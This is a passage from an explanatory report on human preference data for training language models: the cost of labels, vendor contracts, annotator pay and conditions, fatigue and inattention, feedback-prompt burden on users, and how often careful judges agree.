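Both explanations predict the same choices, so collecting more votes can't distinguish them. The votes determine only the product of $\eta$ and $\mu - \frac{1}{2}$. To separate the two, the company needs outside information, such as knowing that A is better at most 70% of the time. Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts judge a few dozen pairs to estimate $\mu$ directly. Their main analysis assumes that the company knows $\mu$ and that it is the same for every user. Under these and some technical assumptions, they prove that the algorithm's estimates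 approach the true distribution of attentiveness as the numbers of users and comparisons grow.

#### What filtering achieved

Cai and Li tested the method on 400 simulated users, each with 50 comparisons. When a simulated user was paying attention, a 27-billion-parameter reward model chose the response. Otherwise, the choice was random. Cai and Li then kept the 80% of users with the highest estimated attentiveness and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on their choices with DPO.

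The table shows how often the trained model beat the original in one set of experiments, in which attentiveness averaged 0.75. The last column shows what filtering could achieve if the company knew each user's true attentiveness.

| Models that wrote the responses | $\mu$ | No filtering | Filtering by estimate | Filtering by true attentiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B and Qwen 0.5B | 0.98 | 58% | 64% | 67% |
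| Qwen 7B and Llama 8B | 0.74 | 60% | 64% | 67% |
| Qwen 7B and itself | 0.5 | 59% | 59% | 67% |

Filtering helped when the models differed and had no effect when they were the same, as the formula predicts. The last column shows that careless users still did harm in the final case, but the algorithm couldn't find them. In other experiments, the gain from filtering ranged from one to six percentage points. Removing a fifth of users worked well when most were attentive, and a stricter filter worked better when more were careless. Removing too many users leaves too little data for training.

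A large difference between the models makes careless users easier to spot, but Cai and Li point out that DPO can learn less from a pair in which one response is far worse. The company would also have to show its customers responses from a model it knows to be weaker. A moderate difference, such as a $\mu$ of 0.74, seems a better compromise.

The greater weakness is that the simulated users differed only in how carefully they answered. The same reward model made their choices, so they all had the same taste whenever they paid attention. Real users disagree for good reasons. If model A writes long, detailed answers and model B writes short ones, a person who carefully chooses the short answer half the time cannot be distinguished from someone clicking at random. When everyone has made the same number of comparisons and $\mu$ is the same for all, ranking users by estimated attentiveness is the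 same as ranking them by how often they choose A. The filter would remove attentive people with minority tastes along with the careless ones, and the training data would favor A's style more strongly than users as a whole do.

Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking the prompts into account, so that $\mu$ could differ between groups. That could help when tastes depend on the subject of the conversation, but it would not separate two people who ask similar questions and want different kinds of answers. In the model, each person's attentiveness is also fixed, although they may read two short answers closely and skim two long ones. Cai and Li propose estimating attentiveness for each comparison instead, so that a company could discard a careless click and keep that person's other choices.

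## What a human comparison costs

A company that can't rely on its users' clicks can pay people to compare responses instead. Lambert (2026) puts the price of one human preference label at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a language model can produce a label for less than a cent. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) cites a lower price of $0.67 per label, which a research team reported paying Google Cloud's annotation service. The paper adds that developers of leading models usually don't disclose what they pay, so all these figures are rough.

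### What goes into the price

Most of the work is reading. The annotators in Du's small study took about 45 seconds per choice, a rate of 80 comparisons an hour. At $20 an hour, each comparison therefore costs 25 cents in pay. The other costs multiply this amount, as an example with invented percentages shows:

| What the buyer pays for | Cost per comparison so far |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds of work at $20 an hour | $0.25 |
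| Training and quality checks, which add 20% to the paid time | $0.30 |
| The vendor's recruiting, management and profit, which add 50% | $0.45 |
| Labels the buyer throws away, a quarter of the total | $0.60 |
| Labels from three people for each pair | $1.80 |

Training annotators takes time because the instructions are long. Lambert describes intricate documents that set out priorities and unusual cases. Quality checks include questions with known answers, which cost as much as any other question but add no new data.

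Labelling each pair three times is the most expensive item in the example. Suppose each annotator picks the worse response 20% of the time, independently of the others. The majority of three is then wrong about 10% of the time, so tripling the cost halves the error rate. The buyer can get the same result for less by asking a third person only when the first two disagree. This averages 2.3 labels per pair and reduces the final cost from $1.80 to about $1.39.

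### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

At 45 seconds each, 100,000 comparisons take 1,250 hours, or about 31 forty-hour weeks for one person. At $1 to $10 each, they cost between $100,000 and $1 million. Three labels per pair would raise that to between $300,000 and $3 million.

A $10 label probably involves longer work, such as reading a long conversation, checking facts or ranking several responses. For 45 seconds of work, $1 equals $80 an hour and $10 equals $800 an hour, which is too much for quick judgments by ordinary annotators. The experts who rechecked Arena's votes took three to five minutes per battle. At four minutes each, 100,000 comparisons would take about 6,700 hours. The next table shows what the annotators alone would cost at several rates of pay.

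| Hourly pay | 100,000 comparisons at 45 seconds | 100,000 comparisons at 4 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | $25,000 | $133,000 |
| $45 | $56,000 | $300,000 |
| $110 | $138,000 | $733,000 |
| $180 | $225,000 | $1.2 million |
| $400 | $500,000 | $2.7 million |

A careful annotator paid $20 an hour costs about as much per comparison as a hurried one paid $110 an hour. A buyer who wants annotators to check facts therefore has to budget for their time as well as their expertise.

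In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT's reward model on rankings for about 33,000 prompts. A year later, Meta collected more than a million comparisons for Llama 2, which would cost between $1 million and $10 million at today's prices. Comparable figures for current leading models are mostly secret. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, a public dataset from 2025, has about 40,000 pairs, and labeling each pair once would cost between $40,000 and $400,000. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* names the HelpSteer series as the best example of open human preference data, and says very few open models come with both the data and an account of how the developer collected it.

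The money spent on comparisons could instead buy demonstrations, which are example answers that people write for a model to imitate. Raghavendra and colleagues cite an estimate of $0.50 to $1 for a human demonstration, about the same as their price for a preference label. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on different mixtures of the two. With fewer than 1,000 examples, models did best when all of them were demonstrations. With larger budgets, models did better when most of the examples were comparisons. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked about as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations. If both kinds of example cost the same, the smaller set would give about the same result for a quarter of the money.

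Spending nothing on demonstrations worked poorly, especially in mathematics, because models trained directly on comparisons often failed to learn the step-by-step format the task required. Spending less than 10% of the budget on demonstrations first fixed most of this problem. Some of the training data in these experiments came from GPT-4o, so the best split between demonstrations and comparisons could be different for data written and judged entirely by people.

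### Buying from a vendor

Developers usually buy labels from a company that recruits and manages the annotators. Lambert, who worked on a team at Hugging Face that commissioned human data, says a typical small contract costs about $500,000 and lasts six weeks. The vendor delivers a batch each week. The buyer often throws away much of the data from the first weeks, when buyer and vendor are still working out what they want from annotators. The buyer hopes to see the data improving its model by the fourth or fifth week.

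At $5 per label, $500,000 buys 100,000 labels. If the six batches are equal in size and the buyer discards the first two, about 67,000 labels remain, at an effective cost of $7.50 each.

The schedule for collecting comparisons is tight because annotators should compare responses from the model being trained, or from a similar one. A reward model scores unfamiliar responses inaccurately. The developer has to keep the model running while annotators work, and the labels can become outdated if the developer can't use them promptly. Demonstrations are less urgent because they don't depend on the current model's responses.

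A team that is new to collecting preference data can waste most of a contract. If its training process isn't ready, it can't test whether the first batches help, so it doesn't know what changes to request from the vendor. The deliveries continue anyway, and in the last weeks annotators may be comparing responses from a model that the team doesn't trust. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that their final models never used.

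Buyers also have limited bargaining power. According to Lambert, vendors can't organize enough good annotators to meet demand, so they favor customers with large budgets or famous names, though they often discount the first batches to attract repeat business. Buyers must book mathematics and programming annotators weeks ahead. Some vendors delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Standard contracts often forbid the buyer from publishing what it makes with the data, which helps explain why so few open datasets exist. Lambert writes as a buyer, and vendors would presumably describe some of these disputes differently.

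### What experts are offered

Few people have the expertise to judge a diagnosis or a contract, though most can judge a simple poem. In October 2026, recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train AI, specialists in condensed matter physics $170, and software engineers up to $120. These rates come from a Bloomberg report summarized in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

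Those are among the highest offers. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, covers nearly 4,000 openings that stated an hourly rate on December 4, 2026. The board calculated the median rate on each recruiting platform, and the table shows the lowest and highest of these medians in four fields.

| Field | Lowest platform median | Highest platform median | Platforms compared |
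|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine and nursing | $37 (Invisible) | $180 (Handshake AI) | 15 |
| Law | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) | $141 (IXO) | 11 |
| Finance and accounting | $18 (Volga Partners) | $180 (Surge AI) | 17 |
| Software and IT | $30 (Rise Data Labs) | $110 (IXO) | 18 |

Pay often depends more on the platform than on the profession. Lawyers on the lowest-paying platform were offered less than a fifth of what software workers were offered on the highest-paying one. Pay varies partly because platforms recruit in different countries. But even among jobs open to US residents, the best-paying platform typically offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one for the same kind of work. The jobs may also differ in difficulty and required qualifications.

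Pay for general work varies just as widely. For jobs in English, the platform medians ran from $12 at OpenTrain AI to $160 at Alignerr. All these figures are advertised pay, so a developer that hires through a vendor pays more, and a worker without steady assignments may earn little in a month.

Many experts are also paid to write rubrics, which are detailed criteria for a good answer, instead of comparing responses. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) reports that AI companies turned to this work because chatbots trained on people's ratings became good at sounding clever but remained too unreliable for much practical work. One such task can take several hours.

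It can be worth paying a higher hourly rate for a rubric than for comparisons, because a language model can use the rubric to grade any number of answers to the same prompt. An attorney who charges $400 an hour and spends four minutes on each comparison produces 15 labels an hour, at about $27 each, and each label covers only two answers. The reuse of rubrics probably helps explain why demand for experts has grown even though AI labels are cheap. Experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work, according to PYMNTS.

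### Pay and conditions

A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a steady income. 凤凰网 reported on Katya, a writer who had lost most of her content marketing work to AI. Like most workers in the article, she used a false name because she feared retaliation. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor, which sells training data to AI developers. An AI system named Melvin interviewed her. To accept the job, she had to sign a contract, pass a background check and install monitoring software on her computer.

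She joined several hundred people who were writing sample questions, ideal answers and grading criteria. Managers called the customer only "the client" and didn't tell her what the project was for. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good. The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the income to rent an apartment. At $45 an hour, two eight-hour days would have paid $720.

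Mercor then offered her a job grading a chatbot's conversations with real users, many of whom seemed to be practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. She had to judge whether the chatbot had followed instructions and used a suitable tone. The offer came on a Sunday evening, and training began 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Since the last project had disappeared so suddenly, she accepted and worked until she had to sleep.

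This is one worker's experience, but the way developers buy data means it could happen to others. A customer that orders weekly batches can change its plans at short notice, and a vendor that hires people project by project can pass the interruption on to them. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a wider workforce that includes professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, people working extra hours on top of full-time jobs, and recent graduates with advanced degrees who can't find work. Many of these people can't easily refuse a job that starts in 45 minutes.

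These conditions also matter to the buyer. Annotators who fear losing a project have a reason to work for as long as it lasts, even when they are too tired to judge well. Annotators who don't know what the buyer wants the data for also have less information to guide them when the instructions don't cover a case.

### Who pays when the labels are free

Arena doesn't pay its voters. If each of its 82 million votes took 45 seconds, visitors spent about a million hours on them, and at $1 per label the votes would have cost $82 million. Visitors gave up less than these figures suggest, because they got free answers to their own questions, sometimes from models that normally require a subscription, and would have read at least one answer anyway. Each battle also requires computing two answers, which either Arena or the companies that supply the models must pay for.

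People who see a choice prompt in ChatGPT get less in return. They already have access to the product, and most wanted one answer. If reading a second response and choosing takes an extra 20 seconds, a million choice prompts take about 5,600 hours of users' time. The company pays to generate the extra responses but not for those hours, so it has less reason to limit prompts than it would with paid annotators.

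### Yupp's attempt to sell users' judgments

Yupp tried to pay users for their choices and sell the results to AI developers. It launched in June 2025 with $33 million from investors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025). Users could question more than 500 models for free. They saw two or more answers to each question, picked one and gave their reasons. Yupp rewarded them with credits, which they could spend on more questions or exchange for money.

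The pay was low. According to Tom's Guide's *This AI chatbot pays per prompt*, a round of feedback usually earned 0 to 250 credits, worth up to 25 cents, and users could withdraw no more than $50 a month. The reviewer made $6 in about 30 minutes but estimated that people would generally earn only $1 to $5 an hour. Each question also cost credits, so users kept only part of what they earned.

Yupp said that better feedback earned more credits. The reviewer found the rewards hard to predict, because users revealed them on a virtual scratch card and equally useful feedback could earn very different amounts. The reviewer noticed that selecting more reasons for a choice earned more credits. If that was generally true, Yupp was encouraging people to tick more boxes, whether or not they had read the answers carefully.

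In March 2026, Yupp announced it was closing. It had attracted more than 1.3 million users and several AI labs as paying customers, but its main product hadn't gained enough traction. In a statement quoted by Infinity Compliance, chief executive Pankaj Gupta wrote that "it's best to acknowledge what's not working early". The company returned its remaining money to investors.

Gupta mainly blamed a change in what developers needed. He sees agents, which combine models with memory, outside services and hundreds of other tools, as the future. Such a system is hard to judge by reading two answers side by side, because much of its work doesn't appear in them. This explanation fits the growing demand for experts who can write detailed criteria.

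Yupp's costs may also have contributed. If every user had withdrawn the maximum of $50 once, the company would have owed $65 million, nearly twice what it had raised. It must therefore have paid most users very little, or nothing. Even small rewards put it at a disadvantage against Arena, which gets its votes for free. Arena's revenue shows that developers will pay for users' judgments. Yupp easily found people to provide them, but too few customers to support the business.

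## Fatigue in annotators and users

People who receive too many requests for feedback may stop answering, answer with less care, or resent the interruption. A company can see its response rate fall, but a random click looks the same in the data as a considered one. Resentment may not show up in the feedback, because annoyed users can leave. Paid annotators lose income if they stop, so carelessness is the main worry with them.

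### Annotators on a long project

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, followed three students who labelled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Rather than comparing pairs, the students marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After practising on 65 tweets, they worked through seven batches of 500 over about ten weeks. The software recorded the time of every label.

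Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With five possible labels, this means two students gave the same tweet the same label roughly 94% of the time at the start and 68% at the end. The sharpest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, came between the fourth and fifth batches.

The researchers also looked for signs that the students were repeating labels without thinking. The average run of identical labels grew from 1.4–1.5 tweets in the practice round to 1.7–1.9 in the last two batches, with a clear increase for two of the three students. These runs are still short, since even a perfectly careful annotator would average about 1.6 if tweets with the dataset's final mix of labels came in random order. The increase is consistent with fatigue, but a change in the mix of tweets could also explain part of it.

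Labeling speed was a poor guide to quality. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the practice round to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. But the students sped up most between the first two batches, when agreement was stable, and they spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on the others. Annotators also get faster with practice, so a developer who removes the fastest annotators may lose some of the best ones.

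Agreement depended most on how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet:

| Time between the first and last label | Tweets | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| More than 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who work at the same time have similar energy levels and interpret borderline cases in similar ways. Alternatively, the students may have talked to each other. They labeled each of 901 tweets within a minute of one another, and although the software hid their labels from each other, it could not stop them from discussing the tweets. If they did, the early agreement was artificially high, and part of the decline came from working separately.

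The later batches also coincided with tests and the end of the semester. In the last batch, the three labels for a tweet were more than 20 days apart on average. Fatigue, busy schedules and less contact between the students could all have lowered agreement, and the study can't separate their effects.

Du measured how quality declined within working sessions, with five annotators using each method. It fell by 0.08 an hour for binary choices, 0.06 for a five-point scale and 0.03 for Du's own slider method. The paper doesn't define "quality", so it is unclear how serious a loss of 0.08 is. The annotators using sliders also found the work easiest, rating its difficulty at 5.4 out of 10, compared with 6.8 for binary choices and 7.2 for the five-point scale. These results are weak evidence because the groups were small and Du advocates sliders.

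### Choice after choice in surveys

Researchers in transport and economics have studied a similar problem for longer. In a stated-choice survey, people choose repeatedly between hypothetical options, such as a cheap, slow train and a fast, expensive one. Their answers may become more consistent as they learn the task, or less consistent as they tire. One can represent both effects by adding a multiplier, $\lambda$, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

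$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\lambda (r_A - r_B)\right).$$

With a gap of 0.8 between two options and $\lambda$ at 1, people choose the better one 69% of the time. This rises to 83% if learning raises $\lambda$ to 2, and falls to 60% if fatigue lowers $\lambda$ to 0.5. Their tastes may change too, as Czajkowski, Giergiczny and Greene (2014) note in *Learning and fatigue effects revisited*. For instance, a tired traveller might start looking only at the price, which would change which option they choose most often as well as how consistently they choose it.

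The evidence for fatigue in these surveys is mixed. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) re-examined the common worry that long surveys tire people out and found no clear trend towards noisier answers in the surveys they tested. In a field study, Doherty, Hutchinson and co-authors found that most respondents' preferences and consistency stayed stable throughout, while nearly all the others showed both learning and fatigue. An average over all respondents could therefore hide a minority who improve at first and then get worse.

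Fatigue may also depend on whether people answer online or by mail. Savage and Waldman (2008) compared the two in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*. *A Systematic Test for Identifying Inconsistency, Learning and Fatigue Effects* (2015) cites this work as evidence that online surveys may produce weaker learning and much stronger fatigue. Preference labelling also happens on a screen, and an annotator can make about 80 choices an hour. Surveys usually involve far fewer choices, so stable answers in a survey do not show that an annotator can stay consistent all day.

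### Does asking annoy users?

In *When a Voice Assistant Asks for Feedback*, Deng and Murari (2021) tested this directly in an experiment with an assistant that sometimes followed its response with a question such as "Did that answer your question?" Both worked at Amazon, so the assistant was presumably Alexa.

They randomly divided 50,000 customers into two groups. One group could hear these questions after fewer than 1% of interactions, and the other heard none. Confusingly, the paper calls the group that heard none the "treatment" group. The table shows how the treatment group differed from the other group after eight weeks.

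| Measure | Customers who heard no questions |
|---|---|
| Conversations with the assistant | 0.09% fewer |
| Days on which they used it | 0.15% fewer |
| Returning the next day | 0.20% lower |
| Unprompted complaints, such as "that was terrible" | 0.38% lower |
| Average satisfaction score | 0.01% lower |

None of these differences is distinguishable from chance. The researchers also compared the groups on the same five measures after three and six weeks, and only one of the fifteen comparisons reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. In that comparison, customers who heard no questions had satisfaction scores 0.02% lower after three weeks. One such result in fifteen could easily be chance, and it doesn't suggest that the questions did harm.

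The trial therefore found no measurable harm from rare questions. But a customer who used the assistant 50 times a week would have heard a question less than once every two weeks. Customers could also answer with one word, while a chatbot user has to read a second response to answer a choice prompt.

Deng and Murari wanted to study more frequent requests without deliberately annoying people, so they analyzed a month of ordinary usage records. The records contained about 34,000 interactions that ended with a request for feedback. They counted "yes", "no", "maybe" or a number as a valid answer, and silence, "stop" or an irrelevant remark as no answer.

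The response rate at first rose with the number of requests, perhaps because customers became familiar with the question. It began to fall at three requests a week for the least active 28% of customers and at four for the next 26%. For the most active 46%, it had still not begun to fall at five, the highest number studied. The pattern remained after the researchers adjusted for differences in device, time and type of request.

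These turning points are less reliable than the results of the trial because the number of requests was not randomized. More active customers tend to receive more requests, and statistical adjustment may not remove every difference between them and other customers. The records also omit customers who stopped using the assistant. Still, resentment seems to explain some of the missing answers. The kinds of question with the lowest response rates also tended to be the ones customers most often cut off with words like "stop" or "enough".

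A feedback request can even benefit a business. INSEAD Knowledge's *Online Feedback Requests Are Effective, Even if Ignored* describes two experiments on a website that offers a free service and a paid one. In the first, 2,038 new users in the United States saw a pop-up asking for a rating from one to five stars, and 2,064 did not. After eight days, the rate of upgrading to the paid service was 29.3% higher among users who saw the pop-up.

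The second experiment followed about 90,000 users from 190 countries for 90 days. As in the first experiment, users who saw the request upgraded more often, and those who dismissed it upgraded as often as those who gave a rating. The researchers suspect that the question reminded people that they liked the site. Among those who gave a rating, 91.1% chose four or five stars, which is consistent with this explanation. The experiments tested the effect of seeing a request but not of seeing it repeatedly, and someone can buy a subscription despite finding a pop-up annoying.

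How a company uses the answers also matters. *Keep The Positive in The Loop* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested a pop-up on a video platform that asked whether people were satisfied, dissatisfied or uncertain. User activity increased, especially among new users, when the platform used the answers to promote videos, but engagement fell when it used them to filter videos out. These results combine the effect of being asked with the effect of seeing different videos, so they can't show how much the pop-up burdened users.

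Chang and colleagues' warning that frequent requests can make users less satisfied is plausible, but testing it requires an experiment that varies how often users receive requests. In *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?*, Zhao, Harper and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 1,508 users of MovieLens, a film website, to one of six recommendation systems that learned from different combinations of ratings and behaviour. A system trained to predict clicks and other actions produced more activity, including more negative actions, than one trained to predict ratings, but users' overall satisfaction did not differ significantly. The study provides no evidence for or against frequent requests, because the researchers prompted each user to answer a survey at most twice, whichever system the user had.

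The survey is a small example of why companies interrupt people. Zhao and colleagues began with a banner, got too few answers, and switched to a pop-up, which is harder to overlook but more likely to get in the way.

### Complaints about ChatGPT's choice prompts

Two posts on OpenAI's forum describe what can happen when people don't want to answer. In *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data*, David Young complained that ChatGPT's two responses appeared in narrow columns on an iPad with the edges of the text cut off, so reading both required repeated sideways scrolling. When short of time, Young often skipped the question or picked a response at random.

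Young also described a prompt that appeared during a private conversation about a parent's illness and end-of-life plans, where the interruption was shocking. Another prompt appeared while Young was using ChatGPT to write the complaint. Young wanted to help improve the product and asked for a comment field, a better layout and a way to turn the prompts off temporarily.

One ChatGPT user wrote in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection* that they objected to testing the product for free and deleted the chat whenever a choice prompt appeared. The company got no preference label, and the user lost the conversation.

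These anecdotes come from people annoyed enough to post, and they don't establish how common such reactions are or whether OpenAI has since changed the feature. But they show that the same prompt can lead one person to refuse and another to click at random. A high response rate therefore doesn't prove that people are answering carefully, particularly if clicking is the quickest way to continue.

### The cost of inattention

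The attentiveness formula for choice prompts also gives an estimate of the effect of careless answers. When attentiveness falls from 1 to 0.7, the better response's lead over an even split shrinks by 30%.

The random error in a percentage shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a lead 0.7 times as large with the same confidence takes about $1/0.7^2$ times as many labels, or roughly twice as many. The next table shows how many labels are needed for model A's expected lead over another model to equal two standard errors, in a comparison where careful people prefer A's responses 60% of the time.

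| Attentiveness | Share choosing A | Labels needed | Cost at $1 per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 96 | $96 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 119 | $119 |
| 0.7 | 57% | 200 | $200 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 396 | $396 |
| 0.2 | 52% | 2,496 | $2,496 |

If attentiveness averaged 0.7, a buyer of 100,000 labels would therefore get about as much information as 49,000 careful labels would provide. The rule is most accurate when the two options are close. When one option is strongly preferred, inattention multiplies the number of labels needed by a larger factor, but few are needed to begin with.

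More labels can make up for this loss only if people are equally inattentive on every comparison. But a tired annotator may still notice a spelling mistake while missing a false claim in a long response. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) studies this problem using the survey formula's multiplier, $\lambda$, but allows it to vary between comparisons. When $\lambda$ is small, the number of labels needed again grows as $1/\lambda^2$.

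Xing distinguishes responses that are hard to compare because they are equally good from those with an important difference that is hidden. Annotators choose the better response 55% of the time if the gap is 0.2 and they pay full attention, and also if the gap is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.1. In the second case, one response is much better, but almost nobody notices. It is impossible to tell which explanation is right from the votes alone, even with millions of them.

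Uneven attention can also put models in the wrong order. Suppose the true scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Annotators easily see that B is better than C, but they miss much of what makes A better than either. After 100 comparisons of each pair, the results could be:

| Pair | True gap | $\lambda$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | A wins 60–40 |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | A wins 60–40 |
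| B and C | 1 | 2 | B wins 88–12 |

A beats both rivals and is the best, but the Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B has 128 wins in total and A has 120. Collecting ten times as many votes on each pair would not change the order.

Such results also contradict the Bradley–Terry model, under which the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. In the example, the observed gaps of 0.4 and 2 add up to 2.4, but the observed gap between A and C is only 0.4. In 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of models, Xing found that mismatches like this made up 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model was correct. Chance alone would produce a figure this large less than 1% of the time.

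The excess was largest for programming prompts, where checking a response may take the most attention. But combining different prompts and voters with different tastes can produce the same mismatches, so they don't establish that anyone was inattentive. The mismatches were also small, since using a single score per model lost only about 0.0013 bits of information per vote after allowing for chance.

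### When annotators shift together

Random clicks make a preference harder to detect, but they don't favor either response. A change that affects many annotators in the same direction can bias the result. For example, if tired annotators all began to prefer shorter responses because they were quicker to read, collecting more labels would make the developer more confident in a distorted result.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that psychological strain could cause such a shift. They suggest that annotators under sustained stress may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and strong validation, and that delay advice. Heavy workloads, insecure jobs or repeated exposure to accounts of violence and self-harm could cause this strain.

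Their model of the effect is simple. Let $p_0$ be the rate at which annotators normally prefer the comforting response, $f$ the share of labels that come from annotators under strain, and $\delta$ the amount by which strain raises that rate. The overall rate is then

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta.$$

If 20% of the labels come from strained annotators, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose one option, an even split becomes 53% to 47%. Collecting more labels does not reduce this shift. If those annotators clicked at random instead, the split would stay even.

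A reward model fitted to the shifted labels would score the comforting response about 0.12 higher. Reinforcement learning could then enlarge the effect. With the drift penalty $\beta$ at 0.1, fully optimizing the training objective would multiply the odds of the comforting response by $e^{0.12/0.1}$, or 3.3. The actual effect would depend on how consistently the reward model scored comforting responses higher and how far training went.

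Shared conditions also make labels less independent. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 annotators who each provide one label and work in groups of 200, with each group under the same conditions. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels are only as precise as 48 independent ones. This correlation doesn't change the average shift, but it makes it harder to measure. It could also defeat the usual quality check, because annotators who shift together may keep agreeing.

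All these numbers are illustrations, and nobody has tested the hypothesis. Reports of severe strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is little direct evidence about people who compare responses. The students who labelled Setswana tweets don't provide a test either, because their labels came to agree less over time instead of shifting in the same direction.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list five predictions that could support or undermine their idea. The most direct is that an annotator's preference for validating responses grows with exposure to distressing material. Testing this would require the private records of companies that collect labels. Outsiders could instead check whether models give especially validating responses to people in distress but not to people asking neutral questions. A positive result would still be ambiguous, because a company might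 have deliberately trained its model to be comforting.

### What reduces fatigue

There is little evidence that breaks, an obvious remedy for fatigue, improve preference labels. *SIPO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, let annotators take breaks as needed during 200 comparisons. It also gave each group of annotators the comparisons in a different random order, which prevents the same comparisons from always coming last but doesn't reduce fatigue. The researchers didn't test whether either measure improved the labels.

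Better tools can make annotation feel easier. In *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (Henley and Piorkowski, 2024), ten people labeled chatbot conversations for 25 minutes in a spreadsheet and 25 minutes in a purpose-built tool. The tool displayed the instructions beside each item, blocked invalid labels and offered short yes-or-no questions to help with hard cases. Participants reported significantly less mental effort with the tool but completed about the same number of labels. The study didn't report whether labels made with the tool were more accurate.

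Every participant completed more labels in the second 25 minutes than in the first, whichever tool they used first, so practice outweighed any slowing from fatigue. The paper concludes that annotators show signs of fatigue after an hour, but it reports no measurement of this and each participant labelled for only 50 minutes, so the claim is not a sound basis for a one-hour limit.

For users, the voice-assistant data suggest a cap of about three requests a week for light users and four for moderate ones. Setting the cap at the point where people become less willing to answer protects that willingness, but it doesn't maximize the number of answers. If the response rate fell from 30% at three requests a week to 28% at four, each person would still give an average of 1.1 answers a week instead of 0.9. A company that counts only answers therefore has a reason to keep asking after people start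 to lose patience. Nobody has established similar limits for choice prompts in chatbots, which take more effort to answer.

Timing and wording had some effect on response rates in the same data. After adjusting for other factors, Deng and Murari found lower rates at night than in the daytime and on weekends than on weekdays. Both gaps widened as people received more requests, though the raw weekend difference was very small. Yes-or-no questions got more answers than requests for a number, but that gap narrowed with repetition, so yes-or-no questions help most when a company asks rarely.

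Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend having all annotators complete a batch within the same short period and watching for runs of identical labels that get longer. They have not tested whether these steps would have prevented the decline they saw. If closer timing raised agreement only because annotators could talk to each other, the labels would look better without being more accurate.

Opt-outs have the least direct evidence, but the attentiveness formula provides an argument for them. Suppose 100 people answer a choice prompt, and 70 judge carefully while 30 click at random to dismiss it. Their average attentiveness is 0.7, so their answers provide about as much information as 49 careful ones. If the 30 turned the prompts off, the company would have 70 careful answers, giving it more information while bothering fewer people. This assumes that the people who leave are the careless ones and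 that their tastes resemble everyone else's. If busy experts opted out first, the remaining answers would be careful but less representative.

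## Disagreement and bias among attentive judges

Rested, careful people still disagree about which response is better, and sometimes most of them prefer the wrong one. Disagreement limits how accurate a reward model can appear on a test. Shared mistakes are harder to notice because the labels look consistent.

### How often careful people agree

Human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons in *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data. That sounds high, but two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Researchers often correct for this with a statistic called kappa:

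$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $p_e$ is the rate expected by chance. With two equally common answers, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.6. Chance agreement is higher when one model usually wins, as in the expert check of Arena's votes. If both people pick that model 80% of the time, $p_e$ is 68%, and the same 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.375. In *Aligning Audio Captions with Human Preferences* (2025), people listened to sound clips and chose the better of two captions. Kappa for their choices ranged from 0.41 to 0.45, equivalent to about 70–72% agreement if both answers were equally common.

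The agreement rate also limits a reward model's measured accuracy, because a prediction counts as wrong whenever it differs from the recorded label. Suppose 89% of people prefer the same response in every pair. Two people chosen at random will then agree about 80% of the time. A perfect reward model would always pick the more popular response, but it would match one person's label only 89% of the time. Now suppose people are unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Two people will still agree 80% of the time, but no model can score above 80%. An agreement rate of 80% therefore implies a maximum accuracy between 80% and 89%.

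*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) cites an accuracy of about 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons. *RLTHF* (2025) reports 91.8% on an HH-RLHF test set. The two tests may have used different labels, so the scores alone don't show how much accuracy could still improve. To estimate the highest achievable accuracy, a developer needs labels from several people on each test pair.

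### Mistakes and differences in taste

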